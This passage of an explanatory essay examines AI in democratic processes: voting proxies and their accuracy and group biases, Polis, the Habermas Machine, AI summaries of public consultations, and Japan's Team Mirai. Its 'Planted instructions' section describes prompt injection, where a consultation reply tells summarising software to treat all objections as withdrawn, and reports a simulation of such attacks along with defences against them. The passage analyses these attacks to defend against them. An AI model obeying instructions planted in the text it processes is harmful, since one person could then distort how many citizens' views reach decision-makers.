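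A different eligibility rule would have stopped the attack. If Beanstalk had counted only money deposited before the proposal appeared, the flash loans would have bought no votes. If users had to hold a deposit for a week before voting, the attacker would have had to take out an ordinary loan, put up collateral and risk losing money for a week.

Beanstalk already had a one-day delay, but it came before the vote, when the attacker did not yet have a majority and the proposal looked unlikely to pass. With a delay between the vote and the transfer, users would have seen that they were about to lose their money and had time to withdraw it. The delay would also have made this use of a flash loan impossible, because the attacker needed the stolen funds to repay the loans in the same transaction. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, a small group of people had to approve changes to its software,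 so its users had in effect added an intermediary.

### Is a small body harder to manipulate?

A small body is usually easier to bribe or threaten than a large electorate. Suppose 100,000 people vote on the car ban and 56 percent support it. An opponent would need to get 6,001 supporters to switch sides. If a council of 51 supports the ban by 27 to 24, the opponent needs to switch only two members. Two would also have been enough on the South Coast board.

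Bribing thousands of voters is also much harder to keep secret. If each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody reports it is 98 percent with two councillors and practically zero with 6,001 voters. A secret ballot prevents the briber from checking whether voters voted as agreed. Councillors usually vote in public so that voters can hold them to account, but this also lets a briber check their votes.

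Legal pressure can be concentrated in the same way. According to Takemura, the gas utility and its allies encouraged mayors and other officials to lobby the South Coast board. The federal prosecutor's warning needed to influence only a few people, and putting that kind of pressure on millions of voters would have been much harder.

A crowd loses much of this advantage when an attacker can automate the work. Forging ten thousand comments takes little more effort than forging ten, and the people whose names appear on them may never find out. A small body has a better chance of noticing. The South Coast staff could see that 20,000 emails were unusual, and the North Carolina commissioners discovered the forgeries by writing back. An automatic count includes no such check unless somebody adds one. But the South Coast staff could not establish how many emails were genuine, and a board that notices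 a suspicious campaign may still take it into account.

Requiring approval from both voters and a council makes it harder to pass a harmful proposal. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of swinging the vote and a 20 percent chance of corrupting the council, and the two are independent, the chance of doing both is 2 percent. But an attacker who wants to block a good proposal needs to succeed with only the voters or the council, and has a 28 percent chance of doing so. Opponents of the South Coast rules needed only to block them. The two chances are not independent if councillors rely on forged public opinion when deciding how to vote.

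## AI proxies that vote on a citizen's behalf

An official login can confirm that a vote came from a registered resident, but not that the resident chose it. If citizens let AI proxies vote for them, every vote would still belong to a real resident, but many of those residents would never have seen the question.

### From digital twins to a legislature of millions

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo introduced the idea of AI proxies that vote on a citizen's behalf, which he called augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes it as a middle way between representative and direct democracy. Parties offer voters bundles of policies because few people have time to judge each policy separately, so someone who likes a party's tax plan has to accept its transport plan too. Under augmented democracy, each citizen would train a "digital twin"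 on their own views, and the twin would judge each policy separately. This differs from electing a single AI politician, such as the "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, which won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, which would process each bill and vote on it according to the citizen's preferences. Lavi presents this as a return to direct democracy. But Rousseau held that a will cannot be handed to someone else, so he would probably have seen the bot as another deputy.

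Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders consider several degrees of delegation in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book. A proxy could advise a citizen how to vote, vote on their behalf, or join millions of other proxies in debating and passing laws. They think proxies could let people vote on hundreds of questions, with more than two options each, and give a fairer say to groups that electoral districts leave unrepresented. But they call voting by proxy far more speculative than advice. They also doubt that people should let AI pass all the laws, and for now they want it to help citizens take part.

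### One vote, step by step

Suppose the city's car ban goes to a vote, and one of the voters is a home-care nurse with a proxy.

The proxy first needs information about the nurse. On *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a public platform where AI agents join online discussions for absent users, each agent interviews its user and keeps notes that the user can read and edit. A voting proxy could also draw on past votes and conversations. The nurse has said that she worries about air pollution and usually votes for green candidates, so the proxy predicts that she would support the ban, but it has no record that she drives between patients all day.

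The proxy can then check its guess with the nurse. Schneier and Sanders suggest that it should ask when it is unsure, and that owners should decide how often it asks. If there are 200 questions a year and she is willing to answer 20, the proxy decides the other 180 alone. If it is right about 85 percent of the time on those, it casts about 27 votes against her wishes. Asking only when it is unsure won't catch a mistake like the car ban, where everything in her record supports the same answer.

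If she doesn't step in, the proxy votes yes. She may later see the vote and correct the proxy, which should improve its next prediction, but the ban will already have passed.

Schneier and Sanders rely on owners to make these corrections. On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform ever revised one, despite weekly emails asking users to review something their agent had done. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and people might check more carefully if the votes were binding. But Low and colleagues point out that a correction changes only what the agent does in future. Its earlier contributions stay as they were unless the user finds and edits each one, so the more active an agent is, the more work its owner has to do.

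### The Brazilian experiment

In 2024, Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo published an early test of AI proxies, using choices that 267 volunteers made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site had 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. It showed volunteers two policies at a time and asked which one they preferred, which produced 8,719 choices.

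They fine-tuned six language models by training them further on examples that each paired a person's choice with a description of that person, including age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The training examples came from half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their descriptions.

The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 77 percent of choices correctly and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models also did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a simple rule, which assumes that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies over one from outside his programme, every model predicted at least 80 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 71 percent for the rule. The rule gives no answer when both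 policies come from the same programme, but the models were right in 65 to 77 percent of those cases.

The models had therefore learned more than the difference between left and right. But in this test they predicted each person's choices from only a short description. Two people of the same age, sex, education, city and politics would have received the same predictions, so the models were proxies for types of people more than for individuals.

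The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers calculated how often each policy won its comparisons, then checked how well a small sample reproduced the results for all 267 people. The answers from a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for about 30 percent of the variation between policies. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 percent. The gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points when the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, so predictions helped most when there were few real answers.

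Combining the six models' predictions by vote was no more accurate than using a single model, which suggests that the models often made the same mistakes. All six models were more accurate for left-wing people than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without one. If people with less education vote less often elsewhere, as they do in Switzerland, the people who could gain most from proxies would tend to get the least accurate ones.

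Some models also changed their answer in more than 30 percent of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the two policies. The researchers concluded that language models were not ready to run such a system. The models tested are now several generations old, so their weaknesses are poor evidence of what a proxy could do today.

### Newer models and richer profiles

AI proxies can be more accurate when they have more personal information. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI versions of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these versions scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 0.86 when they also had the person's survey answers. Versions with only demographic information scored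 0.74.

These scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If someone gives the same answer 80 percent of the time, a score of 0.85 means the AI matches 68 percent of their answers. That is a fair way to judge the AI, since nobody can predict a person's random changes of mind, but it makes the raw accuracy look higher than it is.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less benefit from personal detail. They used AI twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the twins and the people new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

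| Information given to the AI | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no AI) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the response scale, so even random answers score 0.629. Giving the twins hundreds of personal answers did not make them more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts by a statistically significant margin. The personal answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

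The two research groups also calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared one person's answers across many questions, while Peng and colleagues compared many people's answers to one question. Peng and colleagues' measure is less encouraging but more relevant to a referendum, where proxies have to tell supporters from opponents on a single question. However, their study asked about subjects as varied as luxury goods and creativity, and political opinions may be easier to predict.

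AI predictions of people's answers were also often wrong in studies from 2026. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, predicted about 57 percent of answers exactly, rising to about 62 percent with a better method of summarising people's past answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) tested AI personas against the later answers of people in a Dutch survey panel. Accuracy depended more on the kind of answer than on the choice of model. The personas did best on common answers to questions where people vary little, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but no model can infer that the nurse needs her car if nothing in her record mentions it.

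### How proxies can reverse a majority

Even quite accurate proxies can produce the wrong result. Suppose 52 percent of voters support a measure, and proxies vote correctly for 78 percent of supporters and 85 percent of opponents. In a town of 1,000 voters, this would be the expected count:

| | Voters | Proxies voting yes | Proxies voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 520 | 406 | 114 |
| Opponents | 480 | 72 | 408 |
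| Total | 1,000 | 478 | 522 |

The proxies are right about 81 percent of voters, but the measure gets only 47.8 percent and fails. If s is the true share of supporters, a the accuracy for supporters and b the accuracy for opponents, the share of yes votes is

sa + (1 − s)(1 − b).

With these accuracies, a measure needs the real support of about 55.6 percent of voters to win half the proxy votes.

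The result flips because the proxies' error rates differ between supporters and opponents. If the proxies were right about 80 percent of each group, the measure would get 51.2 percent and still pass, though by a smaller margin. Raising accuracy to 85 percent for opponents alone would make the proxies better on average, but the measure would then get only 48.8 percent and fail.

A larger electorate makes this worse, as it does with the shared errors that weaken the jury theorem. If the proxies' errors are otherwise independent, the measure has about a 3 percent chance of passing by luck in the town of 1,000 and almost no chance with a million voters.

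Real models do make uneven errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict how thousands of Americans had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They gave the models each person's ideology, race, gender, age, education and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85 percent of votes correctly, but one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. These errors partly cancelled out, leaving the overall Democratic share 3.1 points off, which would have been enough to reverse the Brexit result if the error had gone against Leave.

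Running Claude again did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of voters. Telling it to avoid under-representing voters' racial or ethnic communities did not help either. In 2020, that instruction raised its largest error for any racial group from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although this group had only 89 people.

Qi and colleagues found that leaving education out of the profile reduced Claude's largest error for any education group by 64 percent, but leaving out race raised its average error for racial groups by 42 percent. Neither change made a significant difference to how many individual votes Claude got right, so an owner who checks only her own proxy could not detect these group errors. Somebody would have to compare the proxies' votes with those of a random sample of their owners.

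### When proxies argue with each other

In the more ambitious proposals, proxies also debate the measure before voting. This could undo the equality that Lavi promises in the title, because a bot that argues better has more influence than its single vote gives it.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and discussed how to divide a budget for AI safety. Agents moved the final budget closer to the wishes of the person they represented if that person told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less than the others. If such differences persist in real use, people who can afford a better model or know how to instruct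 it would have more power.

The researchers then had 746 real people try three ways of setting a budget. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave an average of 7.6 to joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. They rated the first two about equally fair. But the discussion they joined was with four AI agents, not other people. They split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans. Many people might therefore accept a proxy, at least for a technical subject with little at stake for them.

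### Preferences that do not exist yet

So far, proxies have been tested on whether they vote as their owners would. A deeper objection is that people often have no settled preference until they have argued about a question. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that proxies extrapolate from what people have already said, as if their preferences were fixed. Asking people again from time to time could partly solve this. But Lazar and Manuali think proxies would unavoidably stop people from changing their minds by dealing with others who disagree with them.

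Members of the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit chose a migration policy that was not among the options until they had learned more about EU law. A proxy trained on their earlier opinions would have had to predict what they would think after hearing new evidence. It might have predicted correctly, but nobody could have checked the prediction without holding the discussion.

In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their own budgets by 15.4 points on average when they took part directly and by 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. The difference is real but small, so people who used an agent still reconsidered their views. But they had all just been interviewed about the subject or asked to think about it, which would not happen with a proxy that votes without consulting its owner.

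A proxy may also replace missing preferences with the model's own habits. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the subject. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 of the opinions compared came from interviews, and similar wording does not prove that the opinions were wrong. But if thousands of proxies fill gaps in the same way, they will appear to agree on something their owners never considered.

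An AI proxy that perfectly predicts a citizen's vote could still preserve a preference that the citizen might not defend in public. When Swiss voters decided citizenship applications, they discriminated against some applicants, and accurate proxies for those voters would have done the same.

### Civic judgement that weakens without use

Delegation may also weaken people's ability to judge political questions. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* traces this concern to Aristotle, who thought that people acquire good character by practising it, as they become just by doing just acts. John Stuart Mill believed that even occasional public duties teach citizens to weigh interests other than their own. Alexis de Tocqueville thought American juries were slower than judges and made more legal mistakes, but valued them because they taught jurors to take responsibility. On this view, citizens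 who let a proxy vote for them miss the practice that develops their judgment.

Schneier and Sanders share the concern and add that people might start to believe the AI's version of their preferences, which the AI would then use to make its next prediction. If a citizen accepted a wrong guess because it sounded plausible, the proxy would look accurate.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly historical and philosophical. No long-term study has followed citizens who delegated their votes. Surveys of Swiss voters show that voting does not guarantee understanding. The argument is stronger for juries and town meetings, where people have to listen and give reasons, than for marking a ballot alone.

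The main reply is that people already delegate most political decisions to parties and institutions they know little about. Schneier and Sanders point out that most parents never read the books their children's schools assign, and that citizens rarely know which cases their local court is hearing. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent their voters poorly and that a proxy could follow its owner's preferences more closely. A proxy would also give a vote to people who would otherwise not cast one, few of whom would have deliberated anyway. If it handled minor questions, it might leave its owner more time for important ones.

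This is a good reply to anyone who compares proxies with an ideal citizen. But a party has to state its position before the election, its opponents attack that position, and its members can question it. A party also speaks for many people at once, so journalists can examine what it does, while nobody could examine millions of private predictions in the same way. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, prefer to use AI to help people deliberate themselves, which would keep the choice with the citizen.

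### Who answers for a proxy's vote?

Suppose the vote cast by the nurse's proxy helped pass a ban that stops her from doing her job. She could have checked the proxy but did not. The company that built it can say that she agreed to its terms and never corrected the proxy. The city counted the vote properly. Each has some responsibility, but nobody made the decision as a councillor does when voting for a ban.

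Ordinary voters do not have to answer for their votes, which is why they can vote in secret. A proxy is more like a representative with a single constituent, who can dismiss it at any time. Owners who used this power would have more control over their proxies than voters have over a member of parliament, but the record at Habermolt suggests that most owners would not use it.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that delegating decisions to AI would fail to guarantee citizens equal control, a way to contest decisions, or accountability. One reason is that citizens need to know what to expect from someone in order to hold them to account. A politician's past statements provide a standard for judging the next vote, but a company can update its model overnight. If a million proxies run on that model, thousands of votes could change even though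 none of the citizens they represent had changed their minds.

The losing side would then have reason to doubt the result. A recount could confirm how the proxies voted, but not whether the citizens they represented agreed. Lazar and Manuali think people accept defeat partly because everyone can understand and check a majority vote. They want to keep language models out of formal decisions for this reason, and to use them to help citizens find and discuss information.

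Letting citizens inspect their proxies' votes would make mistakes easier to find, but it would weaken the secret ballot, because employers could ask their employees to show them those votes.

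## AI that summarises opinion and drafts common positions

Systems that summarise opinion and draft common positions start from what citizens have said, whereas an AI proxy predicts what a citizen would say. Some look for points on which opposing groups agree, some draft a statement that a whole group could accept, and some sort thousands of replies to a government consultation. All of them leave the decision to somebody else, so their value depends on how much of what citizens said reaches the decision-makers and on what the decision-makers do with it.

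### How Polis finds agreement between opposing groups

Polis is an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organiser writes the first few statements, and participants can add their own, but they cannot reply to one another.

Polis records agreement with a statement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, so each participant has a row of numbers. It places people who voted alike close together on a map, divides the map into groups, and then looks for statements that every group tends to accept. Low and colleagues contrast Polis with systems that produce a single agreed text, because Polis shows how people disagree.

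Suppose 100 residents use Polis to discuss the car ban, and their votes divide them into a group of 80 and a group of 20. Polis scores a statement by multiplying the share of one group that agrees with it by the share of the other, after a small adjustment that matters mainly when few people have voted. The table leaves out the adjustment.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All residents | Score |
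|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban private cars from the centre | 76 of 80 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Exempt care workers from any ban | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72% | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |

A simple count ranks the ban first. Polis ranks the exemption first, because a statement that either group rejects gets a low score however large the other group is. This gives a minority some protection, but only if it is large and consistent enough for the software to treat it as a group. Polis also gives high scores to statements that settle nothing. If 95 percent of each group agreed that the centre should be pleasant, that statement would score 0.90.

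Fake accounts could also distort the result. If some voted together and formed a third group in which only 10 percent supported the exemption, the exemption's score would fall from 0.56 to 0.056.

The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan, where a volunteer project called vTaiwan ran a consultation on Uber in 2015. Supporters of the company and of the taxi drivers agreed on points such as passenger insurance, and the government drew on these points when it wrote new rules. Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, helped set up vTaiwan and then built a successor called Join inside the government.

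*Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) gives a less encouraging later account from Takahiro Anno, a Japanese politician who toured Taiwan with his team. Anno said that people were using Join less, and that it had lost its main champion and its engineering support when Tang left government. Anno builds competing tools, so his assessment is not neutral, but it fits what happened to Oregon's citizen panels, which also worked reasonably well and then struggled for lack of a reliable sponsor.

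### The Habermas Machine

Polis counts votes on separate statements, so it does little with the reasons behind them. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that works with written opinions instead. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

1. About five participants each write a short opinion in private, usually with reasons.
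2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The researchers trained it on rankings that earlier participants had made.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Its counting rule prevents several similar drafts from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
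6. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms. The participants rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The third step uses small AI proxies only to decide which drafts people see. If the proxies predict wrongly, participants can still reject the result.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 British adults on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In one experiment, 75 groups compared its statements with a human mediator's, and participants preferred the AI's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

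The AI's win over the human mediators was modest, and they were fairly weak opponents. They were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for success, not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. Revising after criticism helped the AI elsewhere in the study, where people chose its revised statement over the original about two thirds of the time. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds rather than the minutes the humans needed.

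Participants' views also converged. In one set of groups, the share of groups that unanimously took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Views did not converge in groups whose members read each other's opinions without a mediator. But they converged similarly in rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the quality of the statement may matter more than whether a human or an AI wrote it.

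The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. On average, 29 percent of a group held the minority view, and the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statement and 36 percent after the criticisms. Giving people a chance to object therefore seems to have increased the minority's influence.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike Ireland's assemblies, this one heard no experts and had no stage for gathering evidence. The Habermas Machine does not check facts either, so a group that starts with a false belief may end with a well-written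 statement of it. Participants' approval of a statement therefore does not show that it is free of error.

### Is agreement the right aim?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private, without ever questioning each other directly. Participants also had no control over the agenda, because an AI model generated the discussion questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

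Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe where people still disagree instead of expressing a single view. People may endorse it because it does so fairly. When people write privately, nobody can dominate the discussion, and they may also be more honest. The objection about the agenda is harder to answer, but it applies equally to most human assemblies, where a government usually sets the question.

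Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that an AI system has to optimise for something, such as consensus, while democratic institutions let people lose a vote, keep their views and challenge the decision later. This is a good reason not to treat an AI-written consensus as final, but a weaker reason not to use one as a draft, because a council can still debate the draft and vote it down.

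But people may be reluctant to argue with the AI. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. Participants rated the AI's statements as less biased than the human ones. An article in Communications of the ACM warns that people who see a statement as neutral may examine it less critically.

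### From five people to a thousand

The 2024 experiments used groups of up to five people, but current models can read thousands of opinions at once. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system that seeks approval from a large, varied group may produce short, bland statements. People would also find it hard to check whether a statement fairly represents 1,000 opinions.

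Researchers have proposed dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. The proposal is in line with the finding from Buenos Aires that combining many small discussions works better than one large crowd, but the researchers say the design still needs testing.

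Each level could also remove minority views. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people share a concern and sit at random tables, and each table's statement leaves out anything that only one or two members raised. About 77 of the 100 would then have their concern left out of their table's statement. Only about seven tables would still mention it, so most clusters would probably drop it too. In the small-group experiments, criticism gave minorities extra weight, which might prevent this, but it hasn't been tested with large groups.

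Low and colleagues also point out that although AI speeds up the mediator's work, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A thousand participants therefore need about as much patience as they would with a human mediator.

### What a summary can lose

A more immediate use of AI for governments is reading consultation replies. The British government has built a tool called Consult to do this. Such a tool typically suggests a list of themes based on the replies, which officials correct. The tool then assigns each reply to one or more themes, and officials or the AI write a summary.

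Suppose 1,000 people reply to a consultation on the car ban, including 12 home-care nurses. A summary could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what the nurses said, which may be what the council most needs to know.

| What people wrote | What the summary contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve nurses oppose the ban | "Most residents support the ban" | The minority position |
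| A shopkeeper expects to go out of business | "Some businesses have concerns" | Intensity |
| A nurse explains that she drives between patients all day | "Some residents want exemptions" | The reason |
| Any of these replies | No link to the original | Traceability |

A summary does the most damage when it leaves out people's reasons. A committee that reads only that some residents want exemptions cannot tell whether to exempt care workers or people with expensive cars. Traceability matters because it lets readers recover what the summary left out. If the line about exemptions links to the replies behind it, a councillor can find the care workers' replies in a few minutes.

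A fair test compares AI summaries with what officials did before, and officials rarely read every reply closely. An official who reads 50 of the 1,000 replies at random has about a 54 percent chance of missing all 12 nurses. If the official reads 200, the chance falls to about 7 percent. An AI system that reads every reply could do better if it does not drop rare points from its summary.

Beth Simone Noveck, who studies public participation, proposes five criteria for AI summaries of public opinion in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). A summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and let readers trace its claims to the evidence. The people it represents should be able to contest it, and what officials hear should be clearly connected to what they decide. The last two concern what happens after the AI has finished, so a better model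 cannot meet them by itself.

### An audit of Canada's AI consultation

Canada's government consulted the public on its AI strategy in 2025 and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. It used several language models to classify the responses, and staff reviewed the work at several stages. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared the official summaries with replies in English, about 2,500 on education and 2,750 on trust in AI.

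Each summary had six sentences. Software measured how close each reply was in meaning to the nearest summary sentence, with 1 as the highest score. The average was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. When Mahajan replaced each summary with six random replies, the averages were 0.565 and 0.579, so the official summaries scored 9 and 8 percent lower.

The test favours the random replies. Six whole replies may contain more material than six sentences, and members of the public probably write more like each other than like civil servants. So a minister would not necessarily learn more from six random replies.

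Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9 percent of participants on education and 15.3 percent on trust. These totals mean little, because the study counts a reply as excluded if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 16 percent of scores fall that low in any bell-shaped distribution. Knowing whose replies were excluded is more informative. Software sorted the replies by topic, and an AI model named most of the groups.

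| Group of replies | Subject | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 88% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 79% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 50% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 40% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 33% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 1% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 0% |
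| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 0% |

The summaries were generally furthest from replies that criticised AI. There were exceptions, since sceptics about AI in education were well covered and half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation was not. The summary on trust also mentioned strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation, so a minister who read it would have known that many people were unhappy, but might not have known why.

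Some evidence suggests that the summaries also reduced the intensity of opinions. An AI model rated four of the six sentences on education as more neutral than the replies closest to them. It classified another as supporting a position that the participants with the closest replies opposed. That sentence described an emphasis on critical thinking over narrow technical training, but those participants wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace AI-focused training rather than supplement it.

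Mahajan's argument about missing ideas is less convincing. Mahajan infers selective extraction because most key phrases in the summaries came from participants, but only 13 to 18 percent of participants' key phrases appeared in the summaries. Even a fair short summary would show the same imbalance, because six sentences cannot include all of the participants' 2,000-plus key phrases.

The audit did not include a summary written without AI. Human officials might have left out the same critics, especially in a consultation by a department that wants to promote AI. The results are therefore a good reason to check official summaries, but they do not show that AI caused the losses. Mahajan has released a tool that shows officials which replies a draft summary misses, so they can revise it before publication.

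### Planted instructions

Forged comments make a view look more popular than it is, but each one normally counts only once. A comment containing instructions to the AI can do more damage. Someone might end an ordinary reply about the car ban with a sentence telling the software to treat all objections as withdrawn. If the software follows that instruction, one reply changes how it handles the other 999. An official login would not prevent this, because a real resident could write the sentence.

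Gudiño-Rosero simulated prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in the text an AI reads, using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. Planted text could amplify one view, suppress others or redirect the consensus. How well an attack worked depended on how opinions were divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Gudiño-Rosero made the system more resistant by combining software that detects planted instructions, a structured record of each opinion, and further training of the model.

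The design of the process also affects the risk. In Polis, the wording of a statement cannot change how the software counts votes. In the Habermas Machine, participants rank and criticise the drafts, so they have a chance to notice one that misrepresents them. People who reply to a government consultation usually see the summary only after officials have finished it, if they see it at all.

### Team Mirai

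Anno, the politician who toured Taiwan, is a software engineer who founded the Japanese party Team Mirai in May 2025. The party has 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house and one of the 248 in the upper house, which Anno holds. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* notes that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party has more than two thirds of the lower house, so Team Mirai cannot pass much by itself. Team Mirai plans to build a record partly by submitting bills jointly with other parties, according to Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026).

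The party uses AI to interview people about particular policies. The interviews cover each person's opinion, their reasons for it, and whether it holds up in specific cases. By December 2025, the party had held more than 8,200 interviews totalling about 5,000 hours, an average of about 37 minutes each. But Schneier and Sanders found that most conversations were short and that some were not serious. A minority of long sessions, or people who left the page open, probably account for much of the time.

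Nearly a third of the interview time concerned a bill to reduce the size of Japan's parliament. An AI summary reduced more than 36,000 messages to 13 findings, with dozens of citations to individual contributions. The party publishes the interviews anonymously, so readers can check the findings against what people said much more easily than they could check a six-sentence summary.

Another chatbot turns a conversation into a proposed change to the party's manifesto, and Anno decides whether to accept it. The first full version of the manifesto received about 9,700 suggestions, 98 percent of them through the chatbot. Anno accepted 348, including 190 from the chatbot. On these rounded figures, he accepted about 2 percent of the chatbot's suggestions and most of the roughly 200 that people made directly. Direct contributors had to use a website designed for programmers, so they were probably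 more committed, and some of their changes may have been technical corrections. Still, making suggestions easier to send evidently produced many more that Anno did not want.

Public input clearly changed Anno's platform at least once. In July 2024, during Anno's campaign for governor of Tokyo, someone proposed public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a virus that can be dangerous to babies. Anno added the proposal to the platform within a day. Schneier and Sanders report that it became national policy 19 months later. Anno had lost the election, however, and they do not claim that the suggestion caused the national decision.

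Anno does not always follow popular opinion. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that his party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions before the February 2026 election. The major parties were promising to cut the national sales tax. After reviewing dozens of suggestions on the subject, Team Mirai instead proposed keeping the tax at its existing level, introducing a child tax credit and lowering social insurance contributions. This fits Burke's view that representatives should use their own judgment rather than simply follow their constituents' opinions. The party then won nearly four million votes, although its position on the tax may not have been the reason.

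Anno says that the people who use these tools are not a representative sample and that the AI may misrepresent what they say. He therefore uses the tools to find a range of views and does not count those views as votes. This is sensible, but it leaves him free to choose the views he likes.

The debate on the size of parliament shows why that matters. In October 2026, Team Mirai opposed a plan to cut 31 proportional-representation seats from the lower house. Anno argued that this would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026). *Japan Parties Voice Views on Lower House Seat Reduction* (2026) reports that most other opposition parties also criticised the bill when a committee began debating it in November. But Team Mirai won all 11 of its lower-house seats by proportional representation, so it had an obvious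 interest in opposing the cut. At least one person told the AI interviewer that a smaller parliament would prove that politicians could reform themselves. It is unclear whether the interviews influenced the party's position.

### Does anyone have to answer?

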